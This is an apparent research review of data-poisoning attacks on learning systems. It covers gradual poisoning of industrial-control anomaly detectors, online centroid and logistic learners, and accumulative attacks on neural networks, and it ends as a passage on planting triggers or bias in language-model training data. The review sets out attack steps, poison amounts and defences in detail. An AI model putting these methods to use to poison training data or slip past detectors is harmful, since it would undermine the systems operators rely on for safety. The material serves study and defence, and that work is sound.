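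Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, kept the labels correct and targeted a single test picture. Their "watermarking" strategy blends a faint copy of that picture into the poisoned ones. The attack needed about 50 poisoned pictures to work reliably when the victim retrained the whole network, but only one when the victim retrained just the final layer of an existing network. Later image attacks relied less on such rules of thumb. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximately solved the attacker's two-level problem directly and also worked on networks trained from random starting weights.

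These image attacks blend examples, but they add all the poison at once rather than in steps, and no filter compares it with an earlier model. Chen and colleagues rely on the network to generalise from a faint pattern to a strong one.

### Detectors that retrain on their own data

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, moved towards the attack in stages. They studied detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run water plants, factories and power stations. Other researchers had already poisoned simpler detectors gradually, but not neural networks that model many sensor signals over time. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested the same two attacks and reached a much less reassuring conclusion.

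The detector in both studies is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train it only on normal signals, so it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. In the 2021 study, it raises an alert when

$$\min_{k}\;\max_{i}\;\big|\hat x_{k,i}-x_{k,i}\big| \;>\; h$$

where $x_{k,i}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $k$, $\hat x_{k,i}$ is the rebuilt value, and $h$ is the detection threshold. Because of the maximum, one badly rebuilt sensor is enough. Because of the minimum, the error has to last for a whole stretch of time, so a brief spike does not cause a false alarm.

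Normal behaviour changes over time, so operators retrain such detectors on recent readings. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector trained on old data from a test plant was useless on newer data from the same plant. Both studies assume that operators retrain only on data that raised no alert. This keeps obvious attacks out of the training data but lets in anything close enough to what the detector already accepts.

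The attacker in these studies can falsify some sensor readings, but the control system and the detector receive the same false values. Several earlier studies of how to evade such detectors gave the attacker more freedom by letting it send different readings to the control system and the detector. However, the attacker here knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

The attacker faces the familiar two-level problem with two extra conditions:

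$$\min_{D_p}\; L(x_a,\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(D\cup D_p,\theta), \qquad r(D_p,\theta^*)\le h, \qquad r(V,\theta^*)\le h$$

Here $x_a$ is the attack signal, $V$ is a separate set of normal data, and $r$ is the error that the detector compares with its threshold. The first condition requires that the poison raise no alert, and the second requires the same of normal data. The attacks of Suya and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues impose neither condition. The order of the poison signals also matters here, because an interpolated signal close to the attack would raise an alert if it came first.

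### Choosing the size of a step

Interpolation moves from the last accepted signal towards the attack signal, covering part of the remaining distance each time:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + s_t\,(x_a - p_t)$$

$p_t$ is the last accepted signal, and $s_t$ is the fraction of the remaining distance to the attack signal that the next one covers. If the step is too large, the new signal raises an alert and never enters the training data. If the step is too small, the detector accepts the signal but its predictions hardly change. The attacker therefore adjusts the step based on the detector's response. The attack ends when the detector accepts the attack signal, or when only negligible steps would pass.

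Normal data also limit the attack. Sometimes the retrained detector starts raising alerts on normal signals, a state the researchers call "over-poisoned". They then add clean signals until the alerts stop, which takes time and presumably reverses part of the poisoning.

Detectors usually process a signal in short overlapping windows, so each reading appears in several windows. A false reading has to be consistent with the readings around it in every window that contains it. The poisoned signal therefore has to be much longer than the attack it prepares for, and if the signal repeats, it has to cover at least one full cycle.

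### Following a gradient instead

Interpolation always moves the poison straight towards the attack signal, even if a different change would alter the model faster. Back-gradient optimisation, the other attack in both studies, searches for that faster change. It traces the training updates backwards to estimate how each part of the poisoned signal affected the trained model's error on the attack signal, then shifts the poison in the direction that reduces this error. The shifted poison has to pass the same checks for alerts.

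The gradient calculation is slow. In the 2020 experiments, one round took 33 seconds on long signals, compared with 1.3 seconds for interpolation, and 67 seconds on short overlapping windows, compared with 1.2. The gradient method also depends on the update rule the victim uses in training, whereas interpolation only requires checking whether a signal raises an alert. Because the error does not change smoothly with the poison, a gradient search that starts in the wrong place can also get stuck.

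### How far a sine wave can move

Both studies began with artificial sine waves that had a little random noise. The attacker raises part of the wave, and the size of that rise is the attack magnitude.

In the 2020 experiments, the wave ran from −1 to 1 and the detection threshold was 0.2. When the detector processed a long signal in one piece, interpolation worked up to a magnitude of 0.4. Beyond that, either the poison or normal data set off alerts. The amount of poison needed grew roughly in proportion to the magnitude and also increased with the amount of clean training data. Reaching 0.4 took more poison than clean data, a poison ratio above 100%. The gradient method reached the same magnitudes and sometimes needed more poison.

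The limit of 0.4 is exactly twice the threshold, as in the one-number example. This may be a coincidence, because an autoencoder can produce different outputs for different inputs. But Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that their network was robust partly because it had few parameters, so the attacker could not change its output for one signal without disturbing the others. Such a network would behave much like a detector with a single prediction.

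When the detector used short overlapping windows, the result depended on where in the cycle the attack fell. Neither method achieved an attack of significant size at the peak of the wave, where a raised signal leaves the normal range. Both worked in the trough and on the slope, where the gradient method achieved clearly larger attacks than interpolation. Kravchik and Shabtai think interpolation's larger steps skip solutions that a gradient search can find.

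The limits were much looser in 2021. With unlimited time, both methods could make the detector accept any target the network could output. The last layer can only produce values between −1 and 1, and the normal signal ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so Kravchik and colleagues give 0.5 as the largest possible attack magnitude at the peak. Since the detector tolerates an error of 0.2, the strict limit should be nearer 0.7.

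Kravchik and colleagues consider an attack without a time limit impractical, because normal changes in the process would make the poison ineffective and an operator would be more likely to notice. They stopped each attempt after 300 rounds. The next table shows the largest magnitude that each method reached within that limit, with the number of poisoned signals in brackets. Ten poisoned signals are together as long as the clean training set.

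| Window length | Trough, interpolation | Trough, gradient | Peak, interpolation | Peak, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 (6) | 0.60 (52) | 0.50 (10) | 0.30 (6) |
| 12 | 0.50 (106) | 0.90 (26) | 0.30 (5) | 0.40 (14) |
| 22 | 0.60 (98) | 0.90 (12) | 0.30 (2) | 0.40 (123) |
| 32 | 0.40 (89) | 0.90 (68) | 0.30 (106) | 0.40 (67) |
| 42 | none | 0.90 (85) | none | 0.35 (45) |

As in 2020, attacks in the trough went further than attacks at the peak. Raising the trough by 0.9 brings the signal to 0.4, close to the normal peak of 0.5, so the false value is within the signal's normal range but occurs at the wrong time. Kravchik and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the very largest attacks in the trough needed slightly less poison than somewhat smaller ones.

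Longer windows lowered the final strength of the interpolation attack, which reached 0.8 in the trough with a window of 2, 0.4 with a window of 32, and nothing with 42. The gradient method reached 0.9 with every window from 12 upwards, and longer windows mostly affected how much poison it needed.

That amount was often very large. The largest number in the table, 123 poisoned signals, is about twelve times the size of the clean training set. Unlike a contributor to a fixed dataset, an attacker who controls a sensor can produce that much data by waiting, but each additional cycle gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

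The two studies report magnitudes on different scales. A threshold of 0.2 was a tenth of the wave's full range in 2020 and a fifth in 2021, so the later detector was twice as lenient relative to the signal. The largest attack rose from 20% of the full range for long signals in 2020 to 90% in 2021. The more lenient threshold explains only part of that increase.

### Opposite results on water-treatment data

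Both studies then used the SWaT dataset, recorded at a small water-treatment plant built for security experiments. It contains seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The 2020 study found the detector resilient to all ten attacks it tested, while the 2021 study found most of its seven attacks feasible.

Kravchik and Shabtai took the false readings directly from the recordings. Most lay far outside the range of the training data. On a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1, one false reading was 1.8, and two of the ten attacks used values more than 20 units from normal. Because the sine-wave tests suggested that such strong attacks could not work, Kravchik and Shabtai also tried weaker versions of each one.

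Even then, only four attacks succeeded, all well below their original strength. For three of the four, adding two related sensors to the model stopped the poisoning. The fourth attack, once weakened, was already below the detection threshold without any poisoning. When Kravchik and Shabtai lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, neither method could get that attack past the detector. They concluded that attackers can't easily manipulate detectors of this kind.

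The 2021 study tried each attack with four window lengths, for a total of 28 combinations. Interpolation succeeded in 25 and the gradient method in 20. At the 0.2 threshold, interpolation always succeeded and the gradient method failed once. Nearly all the failures were in three attacks tested at a stricter threshold of 0.1.

Kravchik and colleagues do not cite the 2020 study, so the reasons for the reversal have to come from comparing the set-ups.

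| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten | Seven of the same ten |
| False readings | Recorded during real attacks, then weakened | Simulated by altering normal recordings |
| Start of the poisoning | A signal close to the attack that raised no alert | The true normal signal |
| Signals in the model | Two, or four in later tests | Three or four |
| Window length | 2 | 2 to 30 |
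| Training error to reach | Below 0.01 | 0.001, with no false alarms |
| Retraining | Recent normal data with the poison appended | Continued from the trained model, using the newest poison and recent normal data |

The data probably matter most. The 2021 study lacks the three attacks with the most extreme readings, so its remaining set was easier. It also used simulated attacks, because a recording made during an attack contains the false readings but not what the sensor would have measured otherwise, and attempts to reconstruct those values were too imprecise. Interpolation needs both a clean signal and an attack signal. In 2020 there was no clean signal, so the poisoning had to start from a substitute.

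The 2021 simulations may also have made the attack easier because they changed only the attacked signal. In a real recording, other sensors reflect how the plant responded to the false reading, which gives the detector more unusual behaviour to react to.

The detectors also differed. The 2021 network had a bounded output, a more accurate initial fit and a different retraining method, each of which could change how readily it learned from poisoned data. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

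The number of sensors, at least, can't explain the reversal. For two of the attacks, the 2021 detector modelled the same four signals that had been enough to stop even weakened versions in 2020. Interpolation succeeded with both attacks at every window length, sometimes with only one or two poisoned signals. The 2020 study's broad claim of resilience therefore went beyond its evidence, although the 2021 result comes from simulated attacks and assumes an attacker who knows the detector completely.

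The gradient method was generally stronger than interpolation on sine waves, but on the water-treatment data it did no better and sometimes needed more poison. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that the gradient method's small steps suit artificial signals that depend closely on one another, while larger steps work better on real sensor signals that are less closely related.

### What makes the attack harder

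A lower detection threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps and leaves less room for the finished attack. Two of the seven attacks changed their signal gradually, and at a threshold of 0.2 they needed only one or two poisoned signals at every window length. At 0.1, one of them failed with both methods for every window longer than 2. Setting the threshold too low causes false alarms. Kravchik and colleagues could lower it to 0.05 on the water-treatment data without any false alarms, but that figure applies to one dataset and one way of raising alerts. A plant whose normal signals change faster may need a higher threshold.

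Longer windows usually require more poison. On the water-treatment data, successful interpolation attacks took 1 to 11 poisoned signals with a window of 2 and 5 to 39 with a window of 30. Longer windows also make detection slightly worse. Kravchik and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They put the loss at 2–4%, but the averages they report fall from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with longer windows, a loss of 2–3%.

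Running a short-window detector and a long-window detector side by side had a larger effect in a small test on sine waves. For a magnitude of 0.5, interpolation needed 8 poisoned signals against the short-window detector, 5 against the long-window detector, and 62 against both together. For a magnitude of 0.4, it needed 5, 3 and 12. The attack still succeeded each time. The operator also has to train and run two models, and a false alarm from either one counts as a false alarm for the pair.

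The 2020 study recommended modelling more related sensors, because a false reading then has to agree with several true ones. This is sensible, but the 2021 results show that four signals are not always enough. It also works only if the attacker cannot falsify the additional readings. Kravchik and colleagues point out that related sensors often share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, so an attacker who controls one may well control the rest. Neither study measured whether a larger model would raise more false alarms or need more computation.

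Limiting the network's output is the only measure that still works against an attacker with unlimited time. It works only against readings beyond the limit, so false readings inside the normal range get past it. The operator can't set the limit too tightly, because the detector has to follow genuine changes in the process.

### Later tests

A longer study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), added one attack from each of two other datasets. It tested each attack with two methods and four window lengths, and 14 of the 16 combinations succeeded. The 2021 result therefore does not depend on a single plant, although all three datasets come from water systems and the attacks were again simulated.

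The researchers also tested whether an attacker needs to know the detector exactly. Using sine waves, they designed gradient-based poison for a detector trained by plain gradient descent, then tried it on detectors trained with two other common update rules, Adam and momentum. They report that the poison carried over in 28% of successful cases for Adam and 40% for momentum, but they appear to have counted every success twice. The detailed results list 16 successful attacks on the original detector, of which 9 (56%) also worked with Adam and 13 (81%) with momentum.

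Poison designed for a short window usually worked on detectors with longer windows, but poison designed for a long window mostly failed on detectors with shorter ones. But in this test the researchers added all the poison at once, without checking whether each signal would raise an alert. An attacker who has to avoid alerts at every stage would probably do worse.

None of the 70 combinations tested on the autoencoder succeeded against a different type of detector, a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns in the signal. The poison reduced the network's error on the attack signal by about as much as it had reduced the autoencoder's, but the error stayed above the threshold. An attacker who had more time or aimed for a weaker attack might still have succeeded.

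All of these experiments used fixed recordings, in which a false reading has no effect on the process. In a running plant, the control system responds to the false reading, and its response changes other signals that the detector monitors. Kravchik and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a standard simulation of an industrial process. The poison disturbed the process, so the attacker had to predict the response before each step. The gradient method was too erratic to use, so the researchers continued with interpolation alone.

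Interpolation worked for all four attacks the researchers tried, with between 4 and 11 poisoned signals each. In three cases the number of alerts during the attack fell to zero, from 276, 73 and 133. In the fourth it fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alerts came too late to be useful to the operator. But to prepare the attacks, the researchers ran many simulations and trained additional models to predict how the process would respond. An attacker could hardly do this preparation by experimenting on a real plant. They conclude that recordings alone can't show how well such an attack would work in practice.

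Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested a simpler attack on the water-treatment data. They added recorded attack readings directly to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean set. The detector was trained once, and no earlier model filtered the data, so the attacker did not need to move gradually from clean readings to attack readings.

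| Detector | F1 on clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Autoencoder, sequences of readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |

The ordinary autoencoder got worse gradually and reached its lowest score with 10% contamination. The sequence autoencoder lost half its score, falling to 0.440, with only 1% contamination. Scores hardly changed for principal component analysis, which describes normal data by a few main directions of variation, and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, but both started lower. The neural networks therefore lost their advantage once the training data contained attack readings.

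In another version of the test, Ozbek and colleagues chose the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. At low levels of contamination, these often did less damage than randomly chosen ones. An interpolating attacker faces the same trade-off, since examples that resemble clean data are less likely to be noticed, but the detector learns less about the attack from them.

The random contamination results may overstate the danger. Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random by individual moment, so the readings they added to the training data could come from within seconds of readings in the test. A detector that had learned an added reading as normal would easily accept a test reading taken seconds away. This would especially affect methods that compare each new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and those methods lost the most.

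## How update size and filtering limit gradual poisoning

The experiments on autoencoders measured how far gradual poisoning went, but nobody could calculate the limit in advance. Researchers have derived exact limits for simpler learners that update as data arrive.

An online learner takes one example at a time, adjusts its parameters and moves on:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t, y_t)$$

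At step $t$, one example moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta_t$ times the length of its gradient. With logistic loss, the gradient is never longer than the feature vector $x$, so if the learner rejects inputs longer than $R$, no single example can move the parameters by more than $\eta_t R$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and inputs no longer than 10, each example moves the parameters by at most 0.1, so moving them by 5 takes at least 50 examples. This cap doesn't limit how many examples an attacker can send, so any limit on the total movement has to come from another constraint.

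### A detector with a moving centre

The simplest case is a detector that stores the average of its normal data, called the centre, and raises an alert for any point farther than a fixed radius $r$ from it. The detector recalculates the centre each time it accepts a new point. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes an attacker who wants such a detector to accept a distant point. The detector discards anything outside the radius, so the most effective poison lies just inside it, on the side facing the attacker's goal. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph.

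Recalculating the average moves the centre from $c$ to $c + \eta\,(x - c)$, which is one gradient descent step on half the squared distance between $x$ and $c$, with learning rate $\eta$. Because the filter only accepts points within $r$ of the centre, one point can move the centre by at most $\eta r$. The learning rate depends on how the detector treats old data.

Suppose it starts with $n$ clean points and keeps everything. Each new point is then a smaller part of the average than the one before, and the $i$th poisoned point moves the centre by at most $r/(n+i)$. Adding up these steps gives

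$$D \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

where $D$ is the displacement, the distance the centre has moved towards the goal, measured in radii. The number of poisoned points grows exponentially with the distance.

A detector that keeps everything also becomes slow to follow real changes in normal behaviour, which is the reason for retraining in the first place. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, therefore studied detectors that hold only $n$ points at a time, extending their shorter paper *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. If each new point replaces one copy of the current average, the learning rate stays at $1/n$ and the displacement is

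$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

Replacing a random old point gives the same result on average. The table applies both formulas to a detector that starts with 1,000 clean points and then receives only poisoned ones.

| Displacement in radii | Poisoned points needed if the detector keeps all data | Poisoned points needed if it holds 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
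| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping old data makes a great difference when the centre must move several radii, but almost none when it must move a tenth of a radius. Short distances matter more in practice. Kloft and Laskov found that the centre would have to move 0.06 to 0.18 radii before their detector accepted real attacks on web servers.

Another rule replaces the old point nearest to the new one, which should keep the stored data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points. It moved faster when the data had more features, and with many features this rule was less secure than replacing the average.

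An attacker needs more points when the detector retrains less often. Barreno and colleagues considered a detector that retrains in rounds and starts with no clean data. By their formula, moving the detector's centre three radii takes at least 27 points with four rounds of retraining but only about 10 with ten rounds. Sending all the points in the first round does not work, because the centre cannot move more than one radius in a round and the early points then hold it in place.

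### Clean data that keep arriving

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. A working detector also receives normal data, which pull the centre back. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the new points is poisoned and the detector holds $n$ points. On average, the poison moves the centre outwards by $\lambda/n$ radii per arriving point. The clean points pull it back by $(1-\lambda)D/n$, which grows as the centre moves away. The two are equal when

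$$D = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \varepsilon$$

The average displacement therefore never exceeds the poison ratio, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data poisoned, the limit is 0.053 radii. A detector that holds 1,000 points reaches 90% of this limit after about 2,400 arrivals, of which about 120 are poisoned. Sending more poison at the same rate then adds almost no displacement.

Kloft and Laskov conclude that an attack needing a larger displacement fails even with infinite effort, which is true of the average displacement, but the centre also fluctuates randomly. For 1,000 stored points and 5% poison, their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit. An attacker whose goal lies slightly beyond the limit might therefore succeed by waiting for a large enough fluctuation towards it. Storing more points makes these fluctuations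 smaller.

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. Once the centre has moved, some normal points fall outside the radius, the detector discards them, and the pull back towards the old centre weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of normal points, it returns to an earlier safe state. The average displacement is then at most

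$$\frac{\lambda+\alpha(1-\lambda)}{(1-\lambda)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 5% poison and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. The proof assumes that normal data is symmetric along the direction of the attack, which real data may not be.

The attacks on autoencoders had to meet a similar condition. If a detector with a moving centre still accepts the most typical normal point, it cannot accept any point more than two radii from its original centre. The same limit applies to the detector that always makes the same prediction.

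### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these limits on requests recorded over ten days at a research institute, together with 20 known attacks on web servers. Their detector held 250 points and replaced the one nearest to each point it added. An attacker with full control of the new data had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the stored points. The attack progressed about half as fast as the formula for replacing the average predicts, partly because a poisoned request has to be a valid string of characters and cannot lie exactly where the attacker wants it.

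When clean traffic is mixed in, the formula gives the smallest share of poisoned traffic each attack needs, from 5.5% for the attack closest to normal traffic to 15.2% for the most distant. Simulations closely matched these predictions. The closest attack succeeded when 6% of the traffic was poisoned and failed at 4.5%, while the most distant succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

Supplying 5% of the traffic would be hard on a busy website but might be easy on a quiet one. The limit on false alarms did not stop attacks that supplied a large enough share of the traffic. The limit does keep the centre from moving faster once clean points start being filtered out, but it works only if the operator can measure false alarms on data known to be normal. Kloft and Laskov suggest waiting to train on new data, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough of it to estimate the false-alarm rate.

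### A network monitor that retrains every week

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector for unusual network traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which normal traffic varies, and raises an alert when too much of the current traffic lies outside them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can add traffic to it beforehand. If the added traffic varies enough, the detector learns the route's direction as a normal one.

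The extra traffic here was designed to change the main directions found by principal component analysis. Ozbek and colleagues found that attack readings added to the training data hardly affected the method, but their readings were not designed to do this.

In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increases the extra traffic by a fixed factor each week while the detector retrains on the traffic it has not rejected. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compares weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% on a model of Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes across the United States. The 5% and 15% increases made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. The 1% and 2% increases took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

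The replacement detector, Antidote, chooses its main directions using a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. It also needed a new rule for setting the alert threshold, because the old rule would have flagged too much normal traffic. On clean data, the two detectors performed about equally well. When the attacker added 10% extra traffic in a single training period, the original detector became much worse at telling attacks from normal traffic, while Antidote became only slightly worse.

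A robust measure of spread limits how much an extreme week of data can change the detector. It is most useful against an attacker who poisons the data quickly, because traffic that grows by 1% a week never produces an extreme week.

### Early and late poison

When a learner trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset in random order, the attacker gains nothing from an example's position. An online learner trains on each example once, at the current learning rate, so timing matters. It may train on early poison at a higher learning rate than late poison, but more clean examples follow the early poison, and each can undo some of its effect.

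*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) tested whether update size or filtering matters more. The attacker knows the whole data stream in advance and may alter a limited number of examples, but every feature must stay between −1 and 1. The learner is a logistic classifier that starts from a model trained on separate clean data and then sees 400 examples. The paper compared a constant learning rate with two that decrease, one in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples seen and the other in inverse proportion to the number itself.

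The next table compares these schedules, with the first learning rate set to 1, and shows where in the stream the attacks fell when the attacker cared only about the final model. The schedules in the experiments started from different rates, so the sums describe the shape of each schedule, not how far the models moved.

| Learning rate at example $t$ | Rate at the 400th example | Sum of the first 400 rates | Sum of the first million rates | Where attacks fell |
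|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 400 | 1,000,000 | End |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.05 | 39 | 1,999 | End |
| $1/t$ | 0.0025 | 6.6 | 14.4 | Start |

With the fastest decay, the first 15 learning rates make up half the sum of all 400. A model that goes wrong early has little chance to recover, so poison is most effective at the start. With the other two schedules, clean examples can still repair early damage, so late poison does more harm.

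The results changed when the attacker wanted errors throughout the stream instead of only at the end. Early poison then had more time to cause errors, and under all three schedules the attacks altered examples at the start of the stream or throughout it. The most effective method overall altered a block of early examples, then others at regular intervals to keep the model making errors.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested their attacks on four datasets: artificial points in two dimensions, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and emails. The attacks did serious damage on all but the artificial points. The best of them always did more damage than simple label flipping or an older attack that ignores the order of the data. Models were most vulnerable when the learning rate decayed fastest, and the final model was easier to attack than the whole series of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect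 that both results occur because the model depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest using the average of many recent models instead of the latest one, but did not test this.

A rapidly falling learning rate therefore protects a model only if the early data are clean. The centre-based detector that keeps all its data has this protection. Its learning rate also falls roughly as $1/t$, but the $n$ clean points have already lowered it to $1/n$ by the time the attacker arrives. In the 2018 experiments, the starting model was also trained on clean data, but the learning rate was high again when the stream started, so the first few examples could overwrite much of what the model had learned.

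### Filters that slow an attack and filters that stop it

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied when a filter can keep an online logistic classifier from reaching the attacker's target model. They assumed a constant learning rate and an attacker who can insert poison anywhere in the stream.

The most basic filter rejects inputs longer than $R$. It cannot keep the attacker from any target. The number of poisoned examples needed to get within a distance $\delta$ of the target $\theta^*$ is at most about

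$$C\,\log\frac{\|\theta^*\|}{\delta}$$

so getting ten times closer always takes the same number of extra examples. For small $R$, the constant $C$ is roughly proportional to $1/(\eta R)$. Halving the learning rate or the length limit therefore doubles the attacker's work but rules nothing out.

This is consistent with the reachability threshold, the minimum poison ratio needed to reach many targets of logistic regression. The threshold applies to a learner that fits clean and poisoned data together until their gradients cancel. An online learner never returns to its old data, so the earlier clean examples don't counteract poison at the end of the stream.

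Some filters make a target unreachable. Each example moves the weights only along its own feature vector, forwards or backwards depending on its label. If the filter allows no combination of moves that points from the starting model towards the target, the attacker can't reach the target with any number of examples.

Wang and colleagues analyse two filters that can limit gradual poisoning. One rejects examples that lie too far from the average of their class. The other, the slab filter, measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. Either filter becomes weak once it is loose enough to accept examples near zero, because such examples can point in any direction. A third defence lets the attacker submit only unlabelled examples, which someone else then labels. It can leave the attack easy or make it impossible, depending on the target and on which labels the examples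 receive.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the reverse of the clean model as the target and allowed between 80 and 200 poisoned examples at the end of the stream. The datasets were breast-cancer records, handwritten digits, pictures of bags and sandals, and film reviews. The length limit was the weakest defence and the slab filter was the strongest. In theory, the slab filter made the target unreachable even when it was loose enough to keep 70 to 80% of the clean examples. With strict filters, attacks that were easy in theory sometimes failed because the constant $C$ had become too large for the number of poisoned examples allowed.

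All these guarantees assume that the filter is built from clean data the attacker cannot alter. The centre-based detector lacks this protection because the poisoned data it accepts shifts the region in which it will accept more.

### What strict filters cost

A filter also removes clean data, leaving less to counteract the poison. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example in which every clean input has length 1. A length limit just below 1 rejects all of them, so the poison alone determines the model.

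Clean data repair the damage faster on some tasks than on others. In one artificial problem, each input is either 1 or −1 and its sign is its label, so a single clean example contains everything there is to learn. An attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. Another problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example gives information about only one of them. With the same amount of poison, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

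The same pattern appeared on real data when 10% of the stream was poisoned. Errors were lowest on the breast-cancer records, which have nine features, and highest on the film reviews, which have 100 features and are harder to classify. With weak filters, the attacks on the reviews caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. The best filter settings usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the attack progress too quickly.

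### How earlier batches change the effect of a later one

A cap on the length of each step does not limit how much harm the step does. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, show this with neural networks that update on small batches of examples. For a short step on a batch $S$, the loss on separate test data $V$ changes by about

$$-\eta\;\nabla L(V;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(S;\theta)$$

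Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step on the batch also reduces the test loss. But both gradients depend on the current parameters $\theta$. If earlier poison has moved $\theta$ to values where the gradients point in opposite directions, a step on the same batch increases the test loss.

Pang and colleagues first trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures to an accuracy of 83.38%. One more ordinary batch raised this to 84.07%. Training on slightly altered pictures for a while lowered accuracy by only a few points, but an ordinary batch then lowered it by 4 to 8 points in a single step. When the final batch was altered too, the largest drop was about 12 points, compared with less than 3 for an altered batch without the earlier altered pictures. The attacker needs to know the network's current parameters throughout.

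The largest drop in accuracy came in a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send it their gradients. An attacker in this setting can alter the gradients directly. Accuracy fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update step on an unaltered batch. The attacker had prepared for this drop during 1,000 of the preceding 21,000 update steps. Because this attack used false gradients, the smaller drops are the fair measure of what altered data achieved.

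An operator who watches only accuracy would see a small decline and then a collapse, with no time to step in. Limiting the size of each update more tightly reduced the damage. Accuracy fell to 27.66% when the training procedure clipped every gradient to a maximum length of 10. After the same attack, it was 69.54% with a maximum of 1 and 80.98% with a maximum of 0.1, but such tight limits also slow ordinary learning.

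### Unlimited time

A small learning rate and limits on the length of inputs and gradients all restrict the size of a single update. They don't restrict the total movement, because even the fastest-falling learning-rate schedule in the table has a sum that grows without limit. A schedule that fell fast enough for its rates to have a finite sum would cap the total movement. But the learner could then never follow a large genuine change, so there would be little point in updating it.

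| Limit | One update | Total movement | Attacker with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small constant learning rate | Capped | Grows in proportion to the poison | Delayed only |
| Learning rate falling as $1/t$ | Capped more tightly over time | Grows logarithmically | Delayed, often impractically long |
| Maximum input or gradient length | Capped | No cap | Delayed only |
| Fixed filter that blocks the target's direction | Useful updates blocked | Target unreachable | Stopped while the filter stays fixed |
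| Small poison share, steady clean data | No extra cap | Capped on average for a moving centre | Stopped, apart from random fluctuations |
| Limit on false alarms | No extra cap | Capped for a moving centre | Stopped if the normal data used for the check are trustworthy |

The limits that hold against a patient attacker all depend on something the attacker doesn't control, such as a clean dataset for building the filter or a steady supply of normal data. An attacker who fully controls a sensor, as in the experiments on industrial detectors, can cut off the normal data by replacing every reading. Even when the supply of normal data is secure, the proofs cover only a moving centre and linear classifiers. Clean data may not counteract poisoning in the same way in a neural network, because the network's response depends on its input.

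## Steering language models through training data

Attackers who poison a large language model's training data want to produce a behaviour, such as favouring a certain politician or acting differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. They don't try to set the model's billions of parameters to particular values, because any parameters that produce the behaviour will do. Researchers therefore measure how often the trained model shows the behaviour on test prompts, instead of how far its parameters are from a target model's.

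In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* stresses that planted text also has to survive collection and cleaning, and offers a way to estimate how much survives. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of requests and answers, which may come from contractors or public repositories. Developers can also use a small dataset to compute a steering vector, a direction that they add to the model's internal activity while it runs. Poison in that dataset changes the steering vector but not the model's parameters.

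### The same 250 documents at every size

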